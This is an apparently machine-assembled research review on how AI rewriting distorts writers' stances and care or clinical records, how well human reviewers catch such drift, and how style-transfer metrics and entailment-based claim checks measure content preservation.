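AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on average. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points, while those who already sounded confident (the 90th percentile) gained 2.6.

| How the paragraph or writer seemed | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
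| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.7 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

AI assistance also multiplied by 5.3 the odds that a reader would place the writer at a higher level of education. For example, a 50 percent chance of being placed above a certain level would rise to about 84 percent. The three models had effects of almost the same average size, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions on any dimension.

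The rise in extremity seems to conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, in which heavy AI users wrote more essays that took no side. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Röttger and colleagues gave the models a position the writer had already taken, whereas the essay writers could leave the choice of position to the model. The fall in anger and disgust fits the earlier finding that models soften strongly worded tweets. A text can become calmer in tone while taking a firmer position, so this fall doesn't contradict the rise in extremity.

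In the condition closest to a style edit, the model received the writer's full paragraph and was told to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing its length. Ratings across the 20 scales shifted by an average of 4.8 points for "rewrite" and 6.0 for "improve", ignoring direction. This was roughly half the shift when the model had only the list of reasons (10.2 points) or only the numerical rating (10.5 points). These averages can't be read as rates of content drift, because they include gains in clarity, which people who ask for an improved paragraph usually want.

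### What writers said and what they did

The writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, although choosing it saved them no work because they had already written theirs. In just over half of those cases, they said they chose it because it reflected their opinion better.

The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they found various effects of AI assistance, on a scale where 50 meant ambivalent. Seeming clearer averaged 80.8, and seeming more politically extreme averaged 35.0. Writers were generally most willing to accept the largest effects. Extremity was an exception, which they objected to but mostly left in the text.

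One possible reason is that they didn't know AI could have this effect. To test this, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. One version warned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. Another mentioned only the welcome effects on clarity and relevance, and a third mentioned all four effects. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it. But each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

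The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Their result is evidence against ignorance of the general risk, but a writer who knows the risk can still miss a particular change. The warning described what AI tends to do without pointing to any words in the paragraph. Nobody tested a warning that marked a specific change, such as a deleted "perhaps".

### Weak checking or a fair trade

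Röttger and colleagues describe human review as "at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated writing. Their results also allow a more generous reading, in which writers judged the AI paragraph as a whole and accepted some extremity because they liked its clarity.

Two further experiments suggest that the writers had good reason to like the AI versions. In one, each reader received 20 pence and decided how much to pass to a paragraph's author, knowing that the amount would triple and that the author could return some of it. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. Both advantages were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and where it had changed them little, AI-assisted paragraphs were not significantly more persuasive.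 The distortion itself may not have persuaded people, though, because AI changed impressions most when the human paragraph was weak, so the most altered pairs probably also contained the poorest originals.

A trade-off explains why a writer would choose the AI paragraph, but not the lack of editing. The writers could have kept the clear sentences and toned down the one that went too far. Perhaps they didn't notice it, didn't think fixing it was worth the trouble in a paid online study, or felt that it did express their view.

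The last possibility is hard to dismiss, because people don't always express their opinions well. But Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, and AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. Some of that error may be harmless, such as overrating a writer's education. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) also points to experiments in which writing with AI changed people's opinions, so a writer who says that the AI paragraph fits their view may be describing a view that the paragraph has influenced.

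People can also misjudge the result when they do edit. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like them. They spent at least two minutes on each draft. The edits moved the drafts toward each person's style, as measured by embeddings, but the results were still much closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone. Yet the participants rated the edited drafts and their unaided writing as equally representative of their style. The study measured style, not claims, and the participants may not have cared about features that only software detects. Still, it shows that writers' sense that a text is now their own is a poor measure of how much of the model's wording remains.

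Each reading is probably right about some of the changes. Writers seem to have knowingly welcomed the clarity, but there is little evidence that they knowingly accepted the text becoming more extreme. This may not matter much for an opinion piece, since people are entitled to overstate their own views. It matters more when the text describes someone else. A social worker might sincerely think that "devoted daughter" improves the note about Mr A, but Mr A suffers the consequences if it is untrue.

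### Removing the extremity made the text less popular

If writers don't correct the text, developers could try to make the model distort it less. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with 769 more writers. The models composed paragraphs from lists of reasons, because the polarizing effect had been strongest in that task, so the experiment did not test style editing.

The simpler method added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. The polarizing effect fell from 7.4 to 6.2 points, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = .08). The researchers call the instruction ineffective, though the data are also compatible with a small benefit.

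The second method had the model write ten candidate paragraphs and used two reward models to choose among them. One reward model predicted where readers would place each candidate on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favor). The other predicted, from the list of reasons, where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The selection rule compared how far the two predictions lay from the midpoint:

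δ = |candidate − 50| − |writer − 50|

A positive δ means that the candidate seems more extreme than the writer. To get each candidate's penalty, the system multiplied a positive difference by 0.688 and the size of a negative one by 0.448, because more writers objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. It then chose the candidate with the lowest penalty. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70 and three candidates score 82, 76 and 64. Their differences are 12, 6 and −6, and their penalties are about 8.3, 4.1 and 2.7, so the system picks the third.

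This method cut the polarizing effect by 54.6 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI text in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. The AI's boosts to apparent confidence and clarity also each shrank by about 27 percent. Readers tended to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so choosing paragraphs that seemed moderate also meant choosing ones that seemed less clear and confident.

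The researchers take this as evidence that the effects writers like are hard to separate from the ones they dislike, which would give developers little commercial reason to reduce distortion. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the reward models predicted how readers would react to a whole paragraph, which depends on fluency as well as content. A method that compared the claims in a draft with the writer's reasons might reduce the extremity while keeping the sentences clear. The way the system generated its ten candidates could also have made the paragraphs less appealing. Choosing one of the ten at random would have tested this.

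The rule also ignores which side a candidate takes. It compares only distances from the midpoint, so a candidate scoring 30 would get a perfect result for a writer at 70. This is unlikely when the model has the writer's reasons, but a tool meant to prevent the reversals seen in rewritten tweets would have to check the side as well.

### Do professionals check more carefully?

The opinion writers lost nothing if the AI paragraph was slightly wrong. A doctor or social worker who signs a record can face a complaint or a lawsuit, and usually remembers the conversation it describes. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check more carefully when more is at stake. The available studies of professionals are mostly about clinicians reviewing new AI drafts, not restyled text.

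Clinicians edit more often. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who had volunteered to try an AI scribe in 2024. The physicians changed 85 percent of the 960 notes with editing data, whereas 23 percent of the opinion paragraphs were edited. The median change was only 9 percent of the words, but one physician changed an average of 1.9 percent and another 69.3 percent.

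The comparison is rough, because a clinical draft often lacks facts that the physician has to add. But when the physicians assessed 356 drafts, they found invented information in 11.5 percent and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3 percent. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. The physicians answered questions about each type of error in turn, so the survey doesn't show how many errors they would have caught on an ordinary working day.

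Some clinicians notice when AI changes how certain their notes sound. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. One complained of saying "possibly this" and the AI writing it as definitive. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection. Unlike the opinion writers, clinicians thus have liability as a reason to restore hedges.

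It is less clear how consistently they do so. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, examined 713 edits from 200 notes. Only 29 (4.1 percent) changed how certain a statement sounded, for example by turning "due to" into "likely due to". The low figure could mean that the drafts seldom overstated certainty or that clinicians seldom noticed when they did. The sample contained only edited notes, and nobody checked whether the final versions were correct.

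*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, the larger comparison of drafts and final notes, comes from the same university and covers 62,811 note sections. It found that clinicians made more sections less certain (3,440) than more certain (2,516), while in about 90 percent of sections their replacements didn't change the hedging. The imbalance may be smaller than it looks, because the replacements were longer than the text they replaced, which left more room for hedges, and the researchers' word list had 386 terms for uncertainty but only 46 for certainty.

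One study suggests that clinicians reviewing AI-drafted notes mostly add words, but removing an invented claim requires deleting or replacing them. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero across 248 notes. The drafts may have contained little that needed deleting, or the doctors may have filled in what was missing and trusted the rest.

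Professionals seem more willing to reject a whole draft. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare workers in New York used only 19.4 percent of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Use was higher, at 58 percent, in the hospital described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Physicians there who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86 percent of its wording. They may have chosen only the drafts that needed little work, but they could also have chosen a plausible draft with one wrong sentence.

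None of these figures shows what share of errors reviewers catch. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that relying on a human reviewer assumes both that the person is good at reviewing and that the review happens. They write that the published evidence on AI scribes "speaks to neither" assumption.

Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those errors may be easier to notice than a language model's additions, though, because speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, while the additions usually read well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from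 an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent even among the most experienced. Reading an image is a different task from checking a text, and the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions meant to build their trust.

Unlike these reviewers, a social worker who asks for a warmer version of a finished note can compare it in full with the original, which should make errors easier to find. But they have already checked the facts and expect only the tone to change, so they may skim. Raka and colleagues propose training doctors on AI notes with planted errors and counting how many errors they find. The same exercise with restyled care notes, using changes as small as "sometimes" to "often", would measure how well a social worker's review before signing protects the person described.

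## How does style-transfer research measure whether content survives?

Researchers score most rewrites automatically because their systems produce more text than people can read. To check whether content survives, they have mostly measured how closely a rewrite resembles its source. This detects content drift poorly, because a successful style change also makes the text look different, and a serious factual change may affect only one word. On a test set that separates style changes from content changes, the most popular measure tended to score rewrites higher when people rated them worse.

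### Three scores and the system that copies its input

Researchers usually measure style strength, the degree to which a rewrite shows the requested style, with a classifier trained to recognize that style. Separate scores cover content preservation and fluency, or how natural the text sounds. Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each word from the words before it.

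A system can score well on some of these measures and still fail to change the style or preserve the content. *Style Transfer in Text* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) tested systems that turn the titles of research papers into news headlines and the reverse. One was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and it returned most titles unchanged. Its largest version scored 0.98 out of 1 for content, but the classifier placed only 1.35 percent of its outputs in the target style. Another design scored 99 percent on style and 0.83 on content, but it turned the headline "luxury fashion takes on fitness technology" into "foreign banking carbon on fitness technology".

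*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that a system can inflate its style score by returning random sentences in the target style. Those sentences would also be fluent, so only the content score could show that the original meaning was lost.

Researchers therefore often combine the scores. *AuthorMix* (2026), which presents a system for imitating a particular author, takes the geometric mean of style and meaning:

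Joint = √(style × meaning)

A system that copies its input has a style score near 0, so its joint score is also near 0. But the formula also lets style make up for lost meaning. Suppose a cautious rewrite scores 0.5 for style and 1.0 for meaning, and a livelier one scores 0.9 and 0.6. The livelier rewrite gets the higher joint score, 0.73 against 0.71. That may be acceptable for ranking systems, but a warmer tone doesn't make up for a false statement in Mr A's record.

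Drift may even raise the style and fluency scores, since person-centred notes usually contain wording like "devoted" and the invented quotation. That leaves only the content score to detect both additions.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation, counts how many of the words and short runs of words in an output also occur in a comparison text. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and different forms of the same word. chrF compares short runs of characters, so "visit" and "visits" partly match. In translation, the comparison text is a human translator's version. Style-transfer researchers often have no human version, so they compare the output with the source text instead. BLEU was by far the most common content measure in the 45 papers that Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) surveyed in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic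 Metrics for Formality Transfer*.

The simplest measure of this kind is word-overlap F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in rewrite + words in source)

The original note on Mr A has 10 words. Ignoring case and punctuation, its rewrites score as follows:

| Rewrite | Words | Shared with source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful version | 15 | 7 | 0.56 |
| Drifted version, with "often", "devoted" and the quotation | 20 | 9 | 0.60 |
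| Source with only "sometimes" changed to "often" | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

The measure scores the text with the invented quotation higher than the faithful one. The third version, which makes a false claim about Mr A's lunches and changes nothing else, scores highest. Counting runs of words, as BLEU does, makes the comparison worse. In the faithful version, 3 of the 14 pairs of neighboring words occur in the source (21 percent), compared with 6 of 19 in the drifted version (32 percent).

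Word overlap can misjudge whether content survives because it gives every word the same weight and counts every new word as lost content. "I like this screen" and "I hate this screen" share three of their four words. Lai and colleagues compared collections of sentence pairs and found that word-overlap measures rated reviews with reversed opinions as more similar than paraphrases, which are supposed to mean the same thing.

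### Comparing word meanings

Word Mover's Distance replaces each word with an embedding, so that words with related meanings lie close together. It then finds the cheapest way to move the words of one text onto the words of the other:

WMD = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between word i of the source and word j of the rewrite, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of the text's weight that moves from i to j. Moving "visits" to "comes" adds little to the total distance, so the faithful version scores better than it did on word overlap. Moving "sometimes" to "often" probably adds little too, because the two words appear in similar contexts. The measure also ignores word order. "Mr A phoned his daughter" and "His daughter phoned Mr A" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero.

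Other measures represent the whole text as one embedding and compute the cosine similarity of source and rewrite. Fu and colleagues introduced an early version for style transfer. They took the lowest, average and highest value of the word embeddings in each dimension and joined the results into one long list. To test it, they had three people rate the similarity of 200 pairs of titles. The correlation with those ratings was 0.57. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.)

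Fu and colleagues called this a high correlation, but their scores are easy to misread. Randomly paired titles averaged 0.61, and randomly paired product reviews averaged 0.86. A rewritten review that scores 0.86 might therefore share nothing with its source except that both are reviews. Later embedding models represent sentences better, but changing one word may still barely affect the score.

BERTScore compares texts word by word. It gives each word or part of a word an embedding that reflects its context, finds the closest match in the other text and averages the similarities. This gives a good paraphrase more credit, since "comes" can match "visits". But in the drifted note, nine words also appear in the source and "often" has a close match there, so averaging dilutes the poor matches for "devoted" and the quotation.

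BLEURT and COMET are learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They can learn that "not" matters more than "the", because no fixed rule sets how much each word counts. But they can also learn to repeat the raters' oversights. If raters rarely noticed a change from "sometimes" to "often", a network that predicted their ratings perfectly would rarely lower its score for that change.

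### Hiding the style words

All of these measures penalize the changes that a user asked for. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, tried to remove that penalty by hiding words that carry style. They trained a simple classifier to tell positive restaurant reviews from negative ones and listed the words that influenced it most, such as "horrible" and "refreshing". Before comparing a review with its rewrite, they replaced those words in both texts with a placeholder, so a change from "incompetent" to "amazing" no longer counted as lost content.

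The placeholders helped human raters agree about content, raising their agreement from 0.17 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance. Word Mover's Distance on the masked texts correlated with the raters' judgments at 0.48 on average, slightly better than BLEU at 0.43.

Masking did poorly in a later test. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tried it on changing sentiment in English, Hindi and Bengali and on removing abusive language in English and Hindi. Their table mostly shows lower correlations with masking, although they write that it brought slight improvements. For embedding similarity, masking lowered the correlation in all five cases, including a drop from 0.54 to 0.36 for English sentiment. For BLEU, it lowered the correlation in three cases and raised it in one, by 0.01.

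More seriously, masking can hide added judgments. If researchers built the list of style words from clinical and person-centred care notes, "devoted" could easily be on it, and the method would mask the word before comparing the texts. Mir and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume style words and content words are separable.

### What comparisons with people found

Until recently, many researchers measured content preservation in ways that nobody had checked against human judgments. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, reviewed 89 papers, 66 of which measured content automatically. Those papers used 35 different measures, and researchers had compared only 15 of them with human judgments. BLEU correlated highly with human judgments in some studies and poorly in others. None of the papers described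 its BLEU settings fully enough for others to reproduce the scores.

Lai and colleagues collected 640 outputs from eight systems that made sentences more or less formal, and two people rated each output from 0 to 100. The systems' BLEU scores against the source ranged from 0.47 to 0.65. Sentences that people had written for the same task scored only 0.29, so BLEU seems to penalize good human writing. But the raters gave the human versions lower marks for content than the outputs of five of the eight systems. Either the human writers had let the content drift too, or the raters favored sentences that stayed close to the source, which also raises BLEU scores.

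How well a measure performs also depends on what researchers use it for. In *Multidimensional Evaluation for Text Style Transfer Using ChatGPT*, Lai, Toral and Nissim (2023) reused those outputs and added the human-written versions as a ninth system. BLEURT agreed with the raters on which of two systems was better in 94 percent of comparisons, while BLEU agreed in 58 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Across individual outputs, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.53 for BLEURT, 0.25 for BLEU and 0.54 for ChatGPT acting as a judge. A developer choosing between systems could therefore have relied on BLEURT, because errors on single sentences partly cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help a social worker who has only one note to check.

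These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the systems were much weaker than current chatbots. The 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues used somewhat newer outputs, from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and still found no metric that was reliably best. BERTScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.62 for removing abuse from Hindi text but only 0.21 for the same task in English. The researchers also compared graphs of who did what to whom, a method that should in principle detect a change in whether Mr A or his daughter made the phone call. For changing sentiment in English, its correlation was 0.38, below the 0.54 for plain embedding similarity.

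### How a good correlation can hide a changed word

A measure's scores can closely match human ratings across a large collection and still be wrong on every subtle error. Suppose there are 100 rewrites. Fifty are nonsense, and people rate them 1 out of 5 while the measure scores them 0.30. Another 45 are good, and people rate them 5 while the measure scores them 0.90. The last five stay very close to the source but change "sometimes" to "often". People notice and rate them 2, but the measure scores them 0.95.

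The correlation over all 100 rewrites is 0.93, which would look excellent in a paper. It is that high because the measure separates nonsense from good sentences, and those make up 95 of the 100 cases. Without the nonsense, the correlation is −1, so among the rewrites that someone might use, the measure always gives the wrong one the higher score.

Real data show a milder version of this. When Lai and colleagues restricted their comparison to the best systems, the correlations fell for most measures. In the same data, ratings for content and fluency had a correlation of 0.71, so a measure that only detected clumsy sentences would have seemed to measure content as well. Current models seldom write clumsy sentences. The errors left in their rewrites are more like the five subtle ones, and the old correlations are little evidence of whether a measure can detect them.

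The problem is worse in longer texts, as it is for embeddings. The changed word lowers word-overlap F1 to 0.90 in Mr A's 10-word note, but would lower it only to 0.995 in a 200-word note.

### A test set built around content errors

The best evidence against the similarity measures comes from Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (later retitled *Mind the Style Gap*). They suspected that the measures looked good because of the data used to test them. In the outputs of older systems, the successful rewrites happened to be similar to their sources and the failures were not.

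To break that link, they built a set of 500 rewrites, 100 by hand and 400 with GPT-4o-mini. Each source sentence has two rewrites. One changes the style a lot and is meant to keep the content. The other changes the style less and stays close to the original wording, but contains an error, such as swapped, missing or invented information. Three people rated every rewrite, and their agreement was high (0.77, where 1 is perfect).

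In one example, the task was to make the sentence "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. One rewrite, "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady," names the wrong lunch guest but has a word-overlap F1 of 0.67 with the source. Another, "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch," keeps both presidents but has an F1 of only 0.32.

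The table gives each measure's correlation with human ratings of content. The first two columns of figures are averages over several existing datasets.

| Measure | Outputs of older systems | Human-written rewrites | Constructed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
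| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

BERTScore and BLEURT outperform the model judge on the older outputs, so those results alone would give a researcher no reason to use one. On the constructed set, however, the judge is far ahead, and the values for METEOR and embedding similarity are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The constructed set is no more typical of real rewriting than the older data. Pauli and colleagues deliberately paired content errors with light rewording, so a measure of similarity was bound to do badly. The negative correlation for BLEU shows that its scores don't separate changes in style from changes in fact, and that its earlier success depended on the two occurring together. It doesn't show that BLEU is usually worse than useless. A request to fix a few words in a care record is closer to the constructed set, since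 any error will appear in a text that otherwise matches its source.

Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content measure has to know which style the user requested, so that it can excuse the changes the style requires. They propose one that uses a language model's probabilities. For each of the n tokens in the rewrite, the model calculates how likely the token is under three instructions: to rewrite the source in the requested style, to paraphrase it and to repeat it. The score averages the logarithm of the highest of the three:

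C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

A token that is unlikely under all three instructions lowers the score, because neither the source nor the style explains it. With a small model (8 billion parameters), the correlation was 0.57 on the constructed set but close to zero on the part about sentiment.

For care records, this approach has the same weakness as masking, because it would probably count "devoted" as part of a person-centred style. The test set also accepts additions like this. Its better sentence about the presidents adds that they are great and that the lunch strengthened important ties, neither of which the source states. These additions count as style in a positive rewrite, but under the stricter test for content drift they are an added judgment and an added claim. Even the judge's 0.82 therefore partly reflects accepting changes that a record keeper should reject.

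### Measures proposed or used in 2026

Newer work has moved toward comparing the claims in texts, but not consistently. *AuthorMix* scores meaning with a model that tests entailment in both directions, as the test for content drift does. Because the system is also tuned to raise that score, the researchers check the results with a second measure not used in tuning. This is a sensible precaution against overfitting to one scorer, but the second measure is embedding similarity, which would probably miss a single altered word.

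Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, proposed a different way to fix the content score for rewrites that remove abusive language. They take a weighted average of the rewrite's embedding similarity to its source and its similarity to a human-written version. The second similarity rewards a system for making the changes a person would make. This score can help researchers compare systems, but it requires a human rewrite, and someone who already had a good one of Mr A's note wouldn't need the model's.

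Researchers still use word counts. *PersonaFactory* (November 2026), a paper on rewriting users' requests to chatbots in the style of different personas, reports word overlap, the number of character edits, embedding similarity and a judge's verdict on whether the intent survived. It also reports the share of the source's core words that reappear in the rewrite, ignoring English words of one or two letters. By that measure, the faithful note about Mr A keeps 4 of 7 core words and the drifted one keeps 6. The measure misses additions because it counts only words from the source. It also ignores "no", so changing "Mr A has no pain" to "Mr A has pain" would get a perfect score.

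*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in Russian, remarks that tools for evaluating edits are less developed than editing itself. The largest recent comparison, *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026), gives that view some support. It tested 32 measures in ten languages on texts that models had rewritten in the style of another text. Three people rated each rewrite for factual errors, among other things. The correlation with those ratings was 0.41 for both a simple count of character edits and embedding similarity, 0.45 for GPT-5.5 as a judge, and 0.50 for the much smaller Gemma 4 12B.

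Jangra and de Wynter argue that such correlations are hard to interpret, partly because most rewrites receive the same rating. In English, French, Korean and Bengali, 84 to 94 percent of them got the best possible rating on the questions about content. They propose a different score. First, they use some of the human ratings to train a small model that predicts ratings from a measure's output. They then test it on the rest:

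Quality = (E₀ − E_m) / (E₀ − E_h)

E_m is the average error of those predictions, E₀ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and E_h is the error from using one person's rating to predict the consensus of the other two. If E₀ is 0.5 points, E_h is 0.1 and E_m is 0.3, the measure's quality is 0.5, halfway between always guessing the average and matching a human rater.

By this standard, simple measures came close to the best judges on factual accuracy. The result should be useful to researchers who have human ratings to train on, but less so to someone with a single rewrite and no ratings. It also concerns a measure's typical error, so where most rewrites are factually accurate, a measure can score well without finding the rare one that isn't.

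Jangra and de Wynter also tested whether each measure could pick the better of two rewrites. On factual accuracy, character edits scored 0.75 for agreement with people and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores cover only 251 pairs in which the average ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and at least two of the three raters agreed on the order. If a rewrite differed from a faithful one only by using "often" instead of "sometimes", the pair might have been excluded.

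## Can automatic checks catch an added or altered claim?

On the main public benchmark, good automatic checkers catch between two-thirds and four-fifths of the claims that a source doesn't support. They can do much worse when a rewrite alters a claim by one word and rewords everything around it, unless their instructions specify exactly what counts as a change. They are still better than similarity scores, which measure how alike two texts look, because they check whether one text supports a claim in the other.

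Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, adds to the evidence against similarity scores. For each source passage, a language model wrote a long rewrite meant to keep every fact and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as magnesium to beryllium. A small embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the source than the rewrite in 99.58 percent of 8,327 cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the sources, which made the test hard. But even after Adeola trained the embedding model to favor the faithful version, it did so only 29.37 percent of the time. The paper's printed example of a faithful rewrite also describes the research as "highly detailed", a judgment that isn't in the source.

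### Testing in both directions

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines entailment in ordinary prose more loosely than strict logic does. One text entails another if someone who reads and trusts the first would most likely infer that the second is true. The survey describes paraphrase as entailment in both directions.

Programs that check entailment usually decide whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Most additions fall into the last group. Nothing in the source note contradicts the claim that Mr A's daughter is devoted, so a check that looks only for contradictions would miss the added word "devoted".

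Adeola expresses entailment in terms of sets. If F(T) is the set of facts that a text T expresses, then T₁ entails T₂ when:

F(T₂) ⊆ F(T₁)

A rewrite adds nothing if all its facts are in the source, and it loses nothing if it keeps all the source's facts. Both are true only when the two sets of facts are equal. For this to work, each set must also include the weaker claims that its stronger claims imply. For example, a set that includes "he often skips lunch" must also include "he sometimes skips lunch".

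For this reason, a rewrite that strengthens a claim passes any test of whether it preserves the source's claims, and fails only a test of whether the source supports the rewrite. A weakened claim fails the first test but passes the second. For example, if "often" becomes "sometimes", the source still supports the rewrite, but the stronger claim is lost.

### One claim at a time

A check on two whole texts can report that the source doesn't support the drifted note about Mr A, but not which part is at fault. Claim-by-claim methods split each text into single claims and test each one against the other text. The drifted note contains four claims and the source contains two:

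| Claim | From | Tested against | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A often skips lunch. | Drifted note | Source | No |
| Mr A's daughter visits on Sundays. | Drifted note | Source | Yes |
| Mr A's daughter is devoted. | Drifted note | Source | No |
| Mr A says, "I don't like to be a bother." | Drifted note | Source | No |
| Mr A sometimes skips lunch. | Source | Drifted note | Yes |
| Mr A's daughter visits on Sundays. | Source | Drifted note | Yes |

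Researchers call the two resulting scores precision and recall:

Precision = supported claims in the rewrite / all claims in the rewrite

Recall = source claims that the rewrite supports / all claims in the source

The drifted note has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 2/2, so a check that measures only whether the source's content was kept would give it a perfect score and miss every addition.

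More detailed labels for the source claims solve part of the problem. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, a language model lists the claims in an original paragraph and marks each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped, retracted or dropped in the rewrite. This method should mark the claim about lunch as strengthened. But the list includes only claims from the source, so it would miss the daughter's devotion and Mr A's remark.

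Precision is not enough either. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model that states a single safe fact gets a perfect precision score. If a rewrite of the note said only that the daughter visits on Sundays, its precision would be 1 and its recall 1/2.

Splitting a text into claims can remove context needed to check them. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" leaves the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which can't be checked on its own, so the system replaces "He" with Einstein's name. The guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also require a split to keep relations such as cause, time, condition and attribution.

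A check that splits texts into separate claims can miss drift if the split drops the relation between those claims. Suppose a source reads "Mr A was dizzy. He fell", and the rewrite reads "Mr A fell because he was dizzy". A careless split turns both texts into the same two claims, that he was dizzy and that he fell, so the check passes the rewrite even though it has added a causal link.

Splitting a sentence into separate facts helps most when an addition like "devoted" appears in an otherwise correct sentence. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarizing system that tests each sentence as a whole and then tests each fact in it separately, because the sentence-level test can miss an unsupported extra clause.

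A strict check that requires each text to entail the other will reject many texts that people accept as paraphrases. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a collection of sentence pairs in which annotators found entailment in both directions for 64 percent of the paraphrases, in one direction for 28 percent, and in neither for 8 percent. In one of the paraphrase pairs, one sentence was about getting something and the other was about having a higher chance of getting it. That difference would matter in a medical record, so a record keeper should want the check to reject some of these pairs.

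### Lessons from simplified text

In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) offered an early scheme that sorts errors in plain-language rewriting into insertions, deletions and substitutions. Adding "to Alaska" to "I went on a trip last week" is an insertion, shortening "Yesterday I bought a bagel" to "I bought it" is a deletion, and changing 100 cats to 200 is a substitution. In the note about Mr A, "often" is a substitution, while "devoted" and the quotation are insertions.

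Annotators rated each error by whether the text kept its main idea. That scale suits news better than case records. In a case note about lunch, for example, changing "sometimes" to "often" keeps the main idea, so it would count as a lesser error.

Several of the errors Devaraj and colleagues found would count as content drift today. One system changed "All studies were associated with methodological limitations" to say that the studies were of poor quality, which adds a judgment. In the simplest versions of a set of news stories rewritten by professional editors, 31 percent of the sentences had a nontrivial insertion, and some of these added "experts said" where the matching source sentence mentioned no expert. But the editors rewrote whole articles, so some of that information may have come from a neighboring sentence. A checker should therefore compare each rewritten sentence with the whole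 source, not only with the sentence it replaced.

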